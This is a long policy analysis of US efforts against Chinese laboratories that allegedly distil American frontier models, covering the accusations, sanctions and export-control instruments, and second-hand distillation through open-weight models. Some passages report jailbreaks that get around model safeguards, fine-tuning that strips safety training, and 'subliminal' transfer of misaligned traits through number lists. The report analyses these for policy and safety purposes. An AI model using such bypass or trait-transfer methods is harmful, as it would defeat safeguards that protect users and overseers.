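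The White House made its accusation about Anthropic's Fable 5 the next day. Michael Kratsios, citing government information, said that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between means of access to avoid detection. He also alleged that the company had acquired restricted Nvidia chips. A platform for collecting answers would be strong evidence of intent, but the government didn't publish the information he cited.

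Moonshot denied the accusation and credited its own architecture. According to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), Moonshot employee Randy Xian joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable became public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15. Other AI experts called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that copyright doesn't protect a model's output, which is relevant to whether distillation is theft but doesn't show whether it took place.

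Xian's reply is a good argument against the idea that K3's abilities come mostly from Fable, because Moonshot couldn't have pre-trained such a large model in two weeks. It doesn't rule out late fine-tuning on Fable's answers, which can take much less time. Some customers had used Fable before Anthropic disabled it in June, so Moonshot may have had access for more than 15 days. Moonshot could also have learned from earlier Claude models, as Anthropic had alleged in February.

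Anthropic says Moonshot relayed Kimi users' requests to Claude. Most of these went to Opus models, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*. Anthropic concluded that Moonshot had used the answers to train Kimi. This strengthens the case that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs, but it adds little to the claim about Fable and K3. The public evidence makes some distillation from Claude plausible, perhaps likely, but it doesn't establish that Fable contributed to K3, let alone how much.

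### How much certainty each decision needs

A provider can close an account on suspicion under its own terms, before any student model exists. Officials and courts need more than suspicion, as the table shows for the United States.

| Decision | Certainty required | What a test of the model could add |
|---|---|---|
| Closing an account | The provider's own judgement under its terms | Usually nothing, because the model appears later |
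| Adding a company to the Entity List, which restricts exports to it | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that it threatens US security or foreign policy | A link between the accounts and a product |
| Winning a civil case | More likely than not | Evidence that the defendant used the outputs |
| Winning a criminal case | Beyond reasonable doubt | Support for other evidence of knowledge and intent |

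The Treasury also imposes sanctions by administrative decision, and it can use classified evidence that the sanctioned company never sees. This makes it easier for the government to act against a foreign laboratory, but people outside the government are less able to find mistakes.

Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be considered for "covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks that cross the line into IP theft" (Güldoğan, 2026, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*). A watermark in a student model could help show that distillation happened, but not that the laboratory acted covertly, and it would be a poor measure of scale. Account and payment records are better evidence of covertness and scale.

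The evidence needed that a model was trained on another model's outputs therefore depends on the offence. Fedasiuk wants the government to sanction industrial-scale fraud rather than distillation itself. Officials would then have to prove false identities and evaded controls, but not that a particular answer was used to train a particular model. A provider seeking compensation for harm caused by a student model would still need to prove that the laboratory trained it on the provider's outputs.

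In a US federal court, a judge deciding whether to admit a watermark test would consider whether researchers had tested it and knew its error rate. The defendant would want its own expert to repeat the test. If the provider handed over its key, the defendant could use it to find and remove watermarks in future, so the court might let only a neutral expert hold it. The provider should also be able to prove that it chose the key before the suspect model appeared, because someone who tries enough keys will find one that matches the model's outputs by chance.

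### What training records could add, and who could demand them

An auditor could learn things from training records that can't be learned from the finished model. Useful records would list each dataset's source, how the laboratory obtained it, when it was used in training, and which model generated any synthetic data. They would also include hashes of the files and saved copies of the model from several points in training. The auditor could then search for the provider's preserved outputs and see whether the laboratory got them through an account, a vendor or a web crawl.

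A dishonest laboratory could leave datasets out of its training record. To check for this, the auditor could repeat a short stretch of training from a saved copy of the model, using the recorded data, and compare the result with the next saved copy. A large difference would suggest that the record was incomplete. This would take far less computing than repeating the whole run, but the auditor would need access to the laboratory's code, data and suitable chips.

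An American court can order a company within its jurisdiction to produce training records, and can rule against one that refuses. A laboratory with no American assets may ignore the order. China's Data Security Law also forbids organisations from giving foreign courts or law enforcement agencies data stored in China without official approval, so even a willing laboratory might be unable to comply. American cloud companies and resellers are easier to reach, but they hold records of access to the original model rather than of the new model's training.

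Governments have more influence over a laboratory that wants to sell in their market. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models offered in the EU, including foreign and open-weight models, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for the summary covers synthetic data, and the Commission can request further information. A summary reveals much less than an audit, but a false one would give regulators a specific statement to investigate. The United States could require records from laboratories that want to sell to its government. Neither requirement would stop people from running weights they had already downloaded.

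## Enforcing the ban through sanctions and export controls

A provider can close a foreign laboratory's accounts, but only a government can impose sanctions on it. By early December 2026 the US government had accused several Chinese laboratories by name and threatened them with sanctions, but it had apparently not penalised any of them for distillation. Its legal tools were mostly designed for goods, money and stolen secrets, so they are hard to apply to a service that answers questions.

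### A memorandum, a stalled bill and no sanctions

On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios of the White House sent memorandum NSTM-4 to the heads of federal departments and agencies. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, the memo describes foreign entities, mainly in China, using coordinated proxy accounts and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) to extract capabilities from American models.

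The memorandum offers companies information and help with coordination, and it commits the administration to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. It imposes no penalty, and IAPS points out that it doesn't name the legal authority for one. An analyst quoted in O'Brien's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* thought President Trump might not want to upset Xi Jinping before visiting Beijing in May.

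Representative Huizenga's bill, H.R. 8283, would set up a process for imposing penalties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee moved responsibility for the process from the State Department to the Commerce Department, then approved the bill 43–0 on April 22. Just Security expected that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill, and in June Huizenga offered its text as an amendment to a larger House bill. Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it on November 15, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

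The House has passed its version of the defence bill, but in July the Senate's 50–46 vote on whether to begin debate fell short of the 60 votes required, as MeriTalk reported. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists four bills on chip exports whose provisions lawmakers want in the final version, and H.R. 8283 isn't among them. If Congress doesn't pass H.R. 8283 by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a new Congress, where Democrats will have majorities in both chambers.

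Treasury Secretary Bessent's July threat of sanctions has had no visible result either. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported on October 15 that the government had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the Entity List over distillation. Neither the December 1 roundup by Lau and colleagues nor VOA's December 4 report mentions such a listing.

Two of the accused companies are on US government lists for reasons other than distillation. The Commerce Department added Z.AI to the Entity List in January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernise China's military, and Alibaba is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Yet licensing records show that by May 2026 Commerce had approved the sale of 75,000 advanced American chips to Alibaba. None of the chips it had approved for Chinese buyers had shipped by then.

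### What H.R. 8283 would do to a laboratory

The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to determine which foreign entities had carried out extraction attacks and which had sold them fraudulent accounts. The department would report to Congress 30 days later, with annual updates for three years. It would also publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" on its website.

A committee of several departments would vote on adding the attackers to the Entity List, along with affiliates in which they own at least 50%. The president could also freeze the attackers' property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with them. Anyone who broke such an order would face the civil and criminal penalties in existing sanctions law, which include up to 20 years in prison.

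The president would not have to impose sanctions. Just Security defends this discretion because it lets the government negotiate. The president could decline to impose sanctions if a laboratory ended its campaigns and gave commitments that the government could verify. A law that made sanctions automatic would remove this bargaining power. But after months without a penalty, the laboratories have reason to doubt a discretionary threat.

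The June text published by the U.S. House of Representatives also has drafting weaknesses. Read literally, it requires a vote on the Entity List only for attacks after the first assessment is complete. A laboratory named in that assessment for its 2026 campaigns could face sanctions, but the committee would not have to vote on listing it.

The public list covers attacks "in the past year". If the bill became law on January 1, 2027 and Commerce took the full 180 days, the list would reach back only to about the end of June 2026. It would therefore omit the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, which ended on June 5. A drafter could fix this by covering every attack since a set date, such as January 1, 2025.

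### Four legal instruments

The table compares the four instruments that feature most in the proposals. Three are already law.

| Instrument | Trigger | Legal effect | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Officials have reasonable cause to believe that a company threatens US security or foreign policy | Suppliers need a licence to send it controlled goods, software or technology | May not cover answers from an API |
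| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act | Significant theft of US trade secrets that threatens national security or the economy | The president must choose at least five sanctions from a list | A model's ordinary answers may not be trade secrets |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | The president declares a national emergency over a foreign threat | The government can freeze property and forbid Americans to provide services | Mainly binds Americans and people in the United States |
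| Remote Access Security Act (a bill) | A foreign person uses a controlled item over a network | Commerce could require a licence for that use | Congress hasn't passed it, and Commerce would still have to write rules |

The intellectual property law would be the strongest of these if distillation clearly met its conditions, because it requires sanctions. IAPS's proposed amendment on trade secrets would extend the law to every attacker the government identifies.

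The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is more flexible. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) wants the president to use it to declare an emergency over adversarial distillation and create two levels of sanctions. At the first level, American cloud companies and model providers could not serve a named laboratory, but the laboratory could continue its other business. At the second, the Treasury would block the property of the laboratory and of any company at least half owned by it.

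IEEPA exempts "information or informational materials", and courts relied on this exemption in 2020 when they stopped the first Trump administration from banning TikTok. A company accused of breaking a ban on model services might argue that a model's answers are information too. But the Treasury has long interpreted the exemption to cover only material that already exists at the time of the transaction, which would exclude newly generated answers. No court has settled how the exemption applies to language models.

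### Why a listed laboratory can still get answers

An Entity List designation restricts the supply of items (goods, software or technology) covered by the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. An advanced chip is clearly an item, so an American company needs a licence to sell one to a listed laboratory. It is less clear that a provider supplies an item when the laboratory sends a question to its API, because the model stays on the provider's computers and only the answer leaves.

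BIS has traditionally treated this kind of remote use as a service. It issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 explaining that a foreign customer's remote use of software isn't an export if the customer receives no source code or technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that all three opinions were still on the BIS website in June and that companies widely rely on them.

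CNAS therefore concludes that a listing would require American companies to screen customers and would damage the listed laboratory's reputation, but might not prohibit anyone from processing the laboratory's requests. It thinks the Remote Access Security Act is needed to close this gap. CNAS is inconsistent about IEEPA. It first argues that an emergency order would immediately let the government ban model services, but then argues that IEEPA designations couldn't fully stop API requests without the new Act. The first view is more convincing for American providers, because IEEPA already lets the president forbid Americans to provide services.

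A listing is better at restricting equipment. On November 23 Commerce added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, and six related companies to the list over the suspected diversion of AI chips to China. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, argued that the listing would have almost no effect because Commerce had left out a designation that extends it to more foreign-made products. But according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips worldwide, and Commerce would now deny Megaspeed's licence applications by default.

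Z.AI's experience is more relevant to distillation. It had been on the Entity List for over a year and a half when Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had disrupted distillation by Z.AI and others. If Anthropic's attribution is correct, the listing did not stop Z.AI from seeking access to Claude.

### The June 2026 controls on Claude

For a few weeks in June 2026, Commerce took a much broader view of its powers. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports, without issuing a public rule. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which led Anthropic to disable them for everyone.

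Distillation wasn't the reported reason. Another American company had warned officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, which gave users access to their full ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws. The letter cited two legal grounds:

- a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security
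- a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia

Mayer Brown considers both the scope and the reasoning new. Earlier rules had covered model weights, but Commerce had apparently never treated a model itself as controlled technology. It had also never treated API access as an export, and the Remote Access Security Act would hardly be necessary if BIS could already do so. The second ground concerns particular countries, yet the letter required a licence for every foreigner, including citizens of US allies.

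Commerce began to loosen the restriction on June 26, when it exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees, from the requirement for Mythos 5 in a second letter. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable 5. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to approved partners.

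Commerce withdrew the controls completely at the end of June, less than three weeks after imposing them, but reserved the right to reconsider, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Members of Congress from both parties had asked for the legal basis. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, had sued, arguing partly that the government had exceeded its authority. The withdrawal makes a court less likely to decide that question in this case.

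If Commerce's interpretation was correct, the department could use the same kind of letter to require a licence before an American provider serves Moonshot or DeepSeek, without waiting for Congress. The letter would name a few laboratories instead of excluding every foreigner, so it would do far less harm to ordinary customers. But a provider would have good grounds to challenge it while the three older opinions remained in place.

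### Controlling access and controlling answers

The June letters controlled access to a model, regardless of what the customer asked it. Export law can also control a particular answer because of its content. The Commerce rules cover "technology", defined as information required to develop, produce or use certain items, and the separate rules on weapons cover "technical data". Both sets of rules control information because of what it reveals, and it makes little difference whether an engineer or an AI model wrote it.

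Suppose a customer abroad asks an American model how to sort invoices by date and how to apply a controlled heat-resistant coating to a jet engine blade. Under a control on access, both answers need a licence. Under a control on content, only the coating answer might need one, and only if it contains the specific information that the rules protect and nobody has published that information.

Export controls on the content of a model's answers would do little against distillation. A laboratory that wants to improve its own model's coding has a frontier model write hundreds of thousands of ordinary programs, none of which would need a licence. The programs are valuable as a collection, but export officials classify information item by item. A provider would also have to judge every answer before sending it, and there would be too many for export lawyers to review.

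Export controls are more useful for keeping specific dangerous knowledge from spreading. Mayer Brown suggests that the June letter may have been aimed at the models' offensive cyber abilities rather than at AI models in general. It also suggests that BIS could use a holding category in its control list to publish the technical limits above which a model needs a licence. Providers would then know the rule before releasing a model, unlike Anthropic in June.

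### Whom to penalise first

IAPS wants the White House to name the powers it would use against distillers, and recommends considering both the Entity List and the intellectual property law. It also wants Commerce to consider whether a buyer could use chips to support distillation when deciding whether to allow chip exports or remote access. This would give officials a reason to compare the chip approvals for Alibaba with Anthropic's accusation.

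IAPS would also forbid federal agencies from using models made by an "entity of concern", with exemptions for national security and research. The bill defines that term to include every company based in China, even one that has never distilled an American model. The proposal might be a sensible security rule, but it gives a Chinese laboratory no reason to stop distilling.

CNAS proposes first putting full sanctions on resellers involved in documented distillation campaigns and barring the laboratories from American model services. If the laboratories continued, the government would block their property. The State Department would tell Beijing and the laboratories in advance what conduct would trigger each step. Just Security supports a similar escalation but would begin by putting the laboratories on the Entity List.

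Ryan Fedasiuk's proposal differs mainly in that the government would punish industrial-scale fraud rather than distillation itself. Fraud is easier to prove, and targeting it leaves more room for foreign researchers and companies that use American models openly.

Combining these proposals seems most workable. Fraud should be the offence, as Fedasiuk argues, and the warnings CNAS recommends would show laboratories how to avoid a penalty. The first step could be an IEEPA ban on serving the named laboratories, because an Entity List designation alone might leave API access legal.

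### The case for restraint

Critics of H.R. 8283 accept that large-scale fraud is a problem but worry about the evidence. According to 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, the public list might rest too heavily on what AI companies disclose rather than independently verified facts. The critics want a public summary of the evidence for every accusation, but this would be hard to provide because the current text forbids Commerce from publishing a company's confidential information without its permission. A company could therefore supply the main evidence against a competitor and prevent outsiders from seeing it.

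Sanctions could also disrupt companies that have done nothing wrong. They would have to screen customers, and a full block would affect payments, hosting and licences. According to Just Security, these problems are manageable if officials license harmless transactions in advance and allow time to end existing contracts.

China could also retaliate, which could damage several industries besides the one the sanction was meant to protect. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures in September, and China's restrictions on rare earth exports during its 2025 trade dispute with Washington showed that it has effective ones.

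A more practical argument for waiting is that the companies' own safeguards may be starting to work. The Business Times' source partly blamed them for the delay to GLM-5.5 from Z.AI, which was already on the Entity List. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that providers' safeguards can slow a laboratory that a listing had not stopped.

### An illustrative test of deterrence

A penalty deters a laboratory only if distilling makes the penalty more likely. Let $B$ be the benefit of a campaign, $C$ its cost and $L$ the loss that sanctions would cause. Let $p_1$ be the probability of sanctions if the laboratory distils and $p_0$ the probability if it doesn't. A laboratory that considers only average profit will distil when

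$$B - C > (p_1 - p_0)\,L$$

Sanctions therefore deter it only if distilling raises the probability by more than $(B-C)/L$. The numbers in the table are invented, because nobody has reliably measured the benefit of distillation or the cost of sanctions to these companies.

| Illustrative case | Benefit | Campaign cost | Loss from sanctions | Increase in probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with much foreign business | $100 million | $15 million | $500 million | 17 percentage points |
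| Same laboratory, facing stronger provider defences | $100 million | $60 million | $500 million | 8 percentage points |
| Laboratory already cut off from US suppliers | $100 million | $15 million | $50 million | Impossible (over 100) |
| Reseller that can reopen under a new name | $5 million | $1 million | $2 million | Impossible (over 100) |

In the first case, a laboratory that sees a 10% chance of sanctions if it distils, and none if it doesn't, will still distil. Stronger defences at the provider would change its decision even if the threat of sanctions stayed the same, so defences and sanctions work better together than separately.

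Z.AI's position resembles the third case, although full blocking sanctions could still cost a listed company more than it has already lost. The government loses influence over a laboratory each time it penalizes that laboratory for something other than distillation. Restrictions that apply to every Chinese company also reduce that influence, because a laboratory can't avoid them by behaving well.

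Commerce's November rule on overseas computing applies to companies based in China whether or not they distil. Paul Triolo, a consultant interviewed by VOA, said that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily than others on overseas data centres, so access to those centres could be a valuable bargaining tool. Under guidance issued on December 1, some data centre operators need permission by February 17, 2027 to continue their existing services, and BIS will decide case by case. BIS could consider a laboratory's record on distillation in those decisions, which would give the laboratory a reason to stop.

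### China's response

China's Commerce Ministry has publicly called the accusations groundless and described distillation as common practice. At private talks in Chengdu in July, its officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, a US official told Reuters. The Straits Times reported that they made no specific commitment.

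That offer depends on what counts as theft, which American law hasn't settled either. An agreement on false identities and stolen credentials would be easier to reach, because neither government would have to call distillation itself illegal.

Reuters found no Chinese government document that instructs companies to distil American models, but Beijing does encourage distillation in general. In January 2026, eight agencies published a manufacturing policy that supports industrial uses of the technique. Chinese developers have recently asked the industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins, according to one person familiar with the discussions. If the regulator answered, Chinese companies would have a domestic standard, though nobody outside China could be sure that the regulator was enforcing it.

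### Laboratories and resellers beyond US reach

Sanctions directly bind American companies, which already refuse to knowingly serve these laboratories but don't know who is behind a request. A ban under IEEPA would put more pressure on them to find out, because the Treasury can fine a company that breaks sanctions unknowingly. That could make cloud platforms and routing services check their customers more carefully. But the Treasury could also fine a provider that a skilled reseller had deceived, so the order should protect companies that meet a published standard for checking customers.

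Most of the resellers are abroad. CNAS wants the Justice Department to ask other governments for help against specific operators, and the Treasury to warn banks about payments to them. It also recommends telling providers to look for new companies that share a sanctioned reseller's staff, infrastructure or payment channels, since these operators often reopen under another name. These measures would not affect routing software that a laboratory runs on its own computers.

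Hong Kong and Singapore host much of the resellers' infrastructure, but their governments are unlikely to respond in the same way. Hong Kong suspended its legal assistance agreement with the United States in 2020. Singapore has closer relations with Washington and its own laws against computer misuse, so it may act on stolen credentials, but it has less reason to punish a company for breaking an American provider's terms of service.

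The United States has begun asking other governments for help. On April 24 the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. The critics 何 describes want shared rules with Britain, Japan, Canada and France. H.R. 8283 would require a strategy for working with allies but offers them little in return. It would protect only American-owned models, so the French developer Mistral would not be covered, but a French company that broke OpenAI's terms could be placed on the attackers list.

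The June letters may also have made allies more cautious, since the letters cut off British and Japanese customers along with Chinese ones. A joint rule against fraudulent access to any member country's models would give allies a better reason to take part and make it harder for resellers to avoid enforcement by moving between member countries.

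## Judging the second-hand route through open-weight models

Account checks, traffic monitoring and sanctions all act on whoever queries the frontier model or sells access to it. A laboratory can avoid them through second-hand distillation, which means training on the outputs of a rival's open-weight model that was itself trained on a frontier model's outputs.

### How the route works

Suppose Laboratory A opens false accounts, collects 100,000 coding solutions from Claude, fine-tunes its own model on them, and publishes the weights. Laboratory B, which has never had an account with Anthropic, downloads A's model and runs it on its own computers to generate a million solutions. B then trains its own model on the solutions that pass automatic tests.

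| Step | What Anthropic can see | Who is bound by Anthropic's terms |
|---|---|---|
| A collects Claude's answers | Accounts, payments and prompts | A, if it agreed to them |
| A trains its model | Nothing | A, if it agreed to them |
| A publishes the weights | The finished model | Nobody who downloads them |
| B generates data with A's model | Nothing | Nobody |
| B trains and publishes its own model | The finished model | Nobody |

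B hasn't broken Anthropic's terms, because it never agreed to them. A rule against deceptive access doesn't cover B either, because it told no lies to get access. H.R. 8283 covers only extraction from closed-source models. US trade secret law can apply to someone who knowingly receives a secret that someone else obtained improperly, but Anthropic would have to show that Claude's ordinary answers were secret and that they stayed secret after A published a model trained on them.

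B also gets more from its teacher than A did. Recent Claude models return only a summary of their reasoning, while B can read the full reasoning traces of A's model and the probability it assigns to every token. B can therefore train its own model to match those probabilities as well as the text, and nobody limits how many queries it runs.

B could even skip distillation and fine-tune A's weights directly, starting with everything A's model can do. This is already common. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

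### Chains on the public record

DeepSeek's R1 shows the later steps most clearly. DeepSeek released it on January 20, 2025 under what Lynskey, in *LLM History Series*, calls an "MIT-style licence", which permits almost any use. The release notice expressly allowed people to distil R1 to train other language models. DeepSeek also published six smaller models that it had distilled from R1, using Qwen and Meta's Llama as the students. All of this is established, but whether R1 passed on anything from OpenAI's models is not, since OpenAI has published no test of R1 and DeepSeek denies using OpenAI's reasoning examples.

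An American company has since openly trained a model on a Chinese model's output. Thinking Machines, which former OpenAI executive Mira Murati founded, released the open-weight model Inkling in July 2026. It pre-trained Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, then began post-training with supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data from open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The company says this step used a small fraction of the computing power and that most of it went to reinforcement learning. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) places the Kimi data in the "final training phase", which is accurate only if the phrase means all of post-training.

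*America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, uses Inkling as an example of a longer chain that runs from Western frontier models, through alleged unauthorised extraction, to Chinese open weights and then to lawful training by Western companies. Thinking Machines' own account establishes the last step. The first step depends on Anthropic's accusation that Moonshot distilled Claude, and Anthropic hasn't published evidence that Moonshot's exchanges with Claude helped train K2.5 in particular.

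Kai-Shen Huang of the Taiwanese think tank DSET called this kind of spread a "distillation cascade" in a March 2026 report, *China's AI "Distillation Cascade" Is Hiding in the Open*. CNAS cites the report in support of the claim that other Chinese developers can freely distil from the first developer's models. CNAS also thanks Huang for comments on its draft, so the two shouldn't count as independent sources. Open weights make this distillation possible, but showing that a particular laboratory did it requires the laboratory's own admission or a test of its model.

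Some links described as part of the cascade aren't distillation. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, an article in the newsletter AI Proem, quotes a person at a frontier laboratory as its source for the claims that Kimi K2.5 was built on DeepSeek's V3, and Z.AI's GLM-5 on DeepSeek's V3.2. The newsletter presents these claims as unverified, and they could mean only that the laboratories reused a design. According to documentation it cites, Moonshot started from its own K2 base model and trained K2.5 on about 15 trillion more tokens.

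Public datasets shorten the route because a developer who downloads a teacher's answers doesn't need to run the teacher. In 2023, Stanford's Alpaca team published 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. The s1 researchers published their 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Gemini, a closed model, then replaced those traces with ones from R1, an open-weight model, and reported better results. Yan, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba's cloud business released both a distilled model and its datasets with their paper *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026). They report that the model, which has only 4 billion parameters, outperforms several models of around 32 billion.

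Hobbyists build such chains too. According to Mosaic Theory's *The Distillation Pipeline Is Open for Business* (2026), someone released a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model distilled from Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning traces, and a 2-billion-parameter variant followed within a day. Mosaic Theory is an unsigned blog, and anyone can label a model "distilled from Claude Opus" even if its training data came from elsewhere.

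### How much capability survives

Distilling from a model that was itself distilled can lose a great deal under the worst conditions. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a small language model on text from the previous generation. Later generations lost rare material and accumulated errors. Keeping 10% of the original human-written text in the training data prevented most of the damage. A laboratory that distils second-hand normally has far more human-written text than that in its own pre-training data, and it can also discard answers that fail a test.

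Learning through an intermediate model can even work better than learning directly from the strongest one. In *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant* (2020), Mirzadeh and colleagues trained a medium-sized network to imitate a large one, and found that a small image classifier learned better from the medium-sized network than directly from the large one. A very strong teacher can be too hard for a weak student to imitate, as Busbridge and colleagues also found.

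Inkling is a more realistic case. The table compares it with one of its teachers, Kimi K2.5, and with Claude Fable 5, a frontier model when Inkling appeared. Thinking Machines published these scores and used its own software to run Inkling on some of the coding tests.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Inkling | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only (expert questions) | 29.4% | 29.7% | 53.3% |
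| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 87.9% | 87.2% | 92.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 50.7% | 54.3% | 80.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 51.3% | 63.8% | 84.6% |
| FORTRESS, harmful requests (higher means more refusals) | 54.1% | 78.0% | 96.0% |
| FORTRESS, harmless lookalikes (higher means fewer refusals) | 98.3% | 95.9% | 55.1% |

Inkling beat K2.5 on 13 of the 15 text-based capability tests that Thinking Machines reported, so learning from K2.5 didn't limit Inkling to K2.5's level. It's unclear from this comparison how much the Kimi data contributed, because Thinking Machines also ran more than 30 million attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning and didn't publish a version trained without the Kimi data. Both models remained far behind Fable 5 on three of the four capability tests in the table, so whatever capabilities Inkling gained through K2.5 were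 not enough to reach the frontier of July 2026.

A second-hand teacher may also be better than the original at some skills. In Lebovic's tests for Dual Use, Chinese models that had allegedly learned from Claude Opus 4.6, such as Qwen 3.6 Plus, regularly outperformed it across ten simulated break-ins. A laboratory that wanted those cyber skills would have had little reason to prefer Opus as a teacher.

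A model's price matters as well as its strength. At early 2025 list prices, $100,000 bought about 1.7 billion output tokens from OpenAI's o1 or 45 billion from DeepSeek's R1. At R1's price, a developer can afford to generate many solutions to each problem and keep the ones that pass a check.

*Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal and colleagues, 2024) tested this trade-off by generating mathematics solutions with Google's 9-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. Each had the same computing budget, so the smaller model produced three solutions for every one from the larger. Models trained on the smaller model's solutions generally did better. Those solutions covered more problems and more ways of solving them, although more of them reached a correct answer through faulty reasoning. The OpenThoughts researchers similarly found in 2025 that training on outputs from Alibaba's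 QwQ-32B gave better results than training on R1's, even though QwQ-32B itself scored lower than R1 on the target skills.

These results come mostly from mathematics and coding, where a program can discard bad answers. For work that no program can check, the student's developer may need the best available judge, and a second-hand model is a weaker one.

### Safeguards and hidden traits

The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* warns that distilled models may not retain the original model's guardrails. For example, a developer that collects only coding solutions from Claude has few refusals to train on.

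The safeguards of a second-hand student depend mainly on its own developer, which can add them back. Inkling scores 24 percentage points higher than K2.5 on refusing harmful requests because Thinking Machines trained it to refuse them. The company also trained Inkling to answer directly on subjects that censors might suppress, and an evaluation by another AI company, Cognition, found that it did.

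Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove the model's safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, undid a model's safety training. That experiment used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so closed models are exposed too if their providers let customers fine-tune them. Those providers can withdraw the service, but a developer can't stop people from fine-tuning weights they have already downloaded.

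Traits can also pass between models without appearing in the text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a GPT-4.1 nano model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number, then fine-tuned an ordinary copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another experiment, a model fine-tuned on number lists from a model trained to behave badly gave harmful answers to unrelated questions.

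The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A simplified calculation shows why. Let both models start with the same weights $\theta_0$, and let a small change $\Delta_T$ turn the teacher into an owl-lover. For any input, $J$ is the matrix that converts small changes in the weights into changes in the output, so the teacher's output moves by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one small training step of size $\eta$ towards that output, using squared error, its weights change by

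$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T$$

and so

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S \approx \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's weights never move away from the teacher's change, even when the input has nothing to do with owls. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so the argument no longer holds.

This suggests that hidden traits are unlikely to pass from Claude to a Qwen model, because the two are built on different base models. They could pass from one Qwen model to another, a common pairing. If a developer strips the refusals from a Qwen model and uses it to write training data for a second Qwen model built on the same base, filtering out harmful text may not protect the second model. Testing its behaviour after training is safer than inspecting the data alone.

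### Losing the trail

A frontier provider that struggles to prove distillation by one laboratory will find it much harder to prove after another training step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A's model has inherited a green-list watermark from its teacher and picks green tokens 26.5% of the time instead of 25%. The number of tokens needed to detect an excess $\epsilon$ is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{z^2\,\gamma(1-\gamma)}{\epsilon^2}$$

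where $\gamma$ is the green share of the vocabulary and $z$ is the number of standard deviations required. With $z$ at 3.4, an investigator needs about 9,600 suitable tokens from A's model. If B's model inherits only a tenth of the excess, the investigator needs about 960,000, and ordinary fine-tuning might remove the rest.

Even a positive result could come from B having used A's model rather than from any contact between B and Anthropic. An agency that treated the result as proof of unauthorised distillation could sanction a company that had lawfully downloaded a public model.

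### Licences, labels and purchasing rules

The developer that publishes a model chooses its licence, and an unauthorised distiller has little reason to forbid others from distilling its model in turn. Licence terms are more useful for American open-weight models. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, for example, lets developers train other models on Llama's outputs, but requires them to put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name if they distribute it. If the developer complies, the name shows the new model's connection to Llama.

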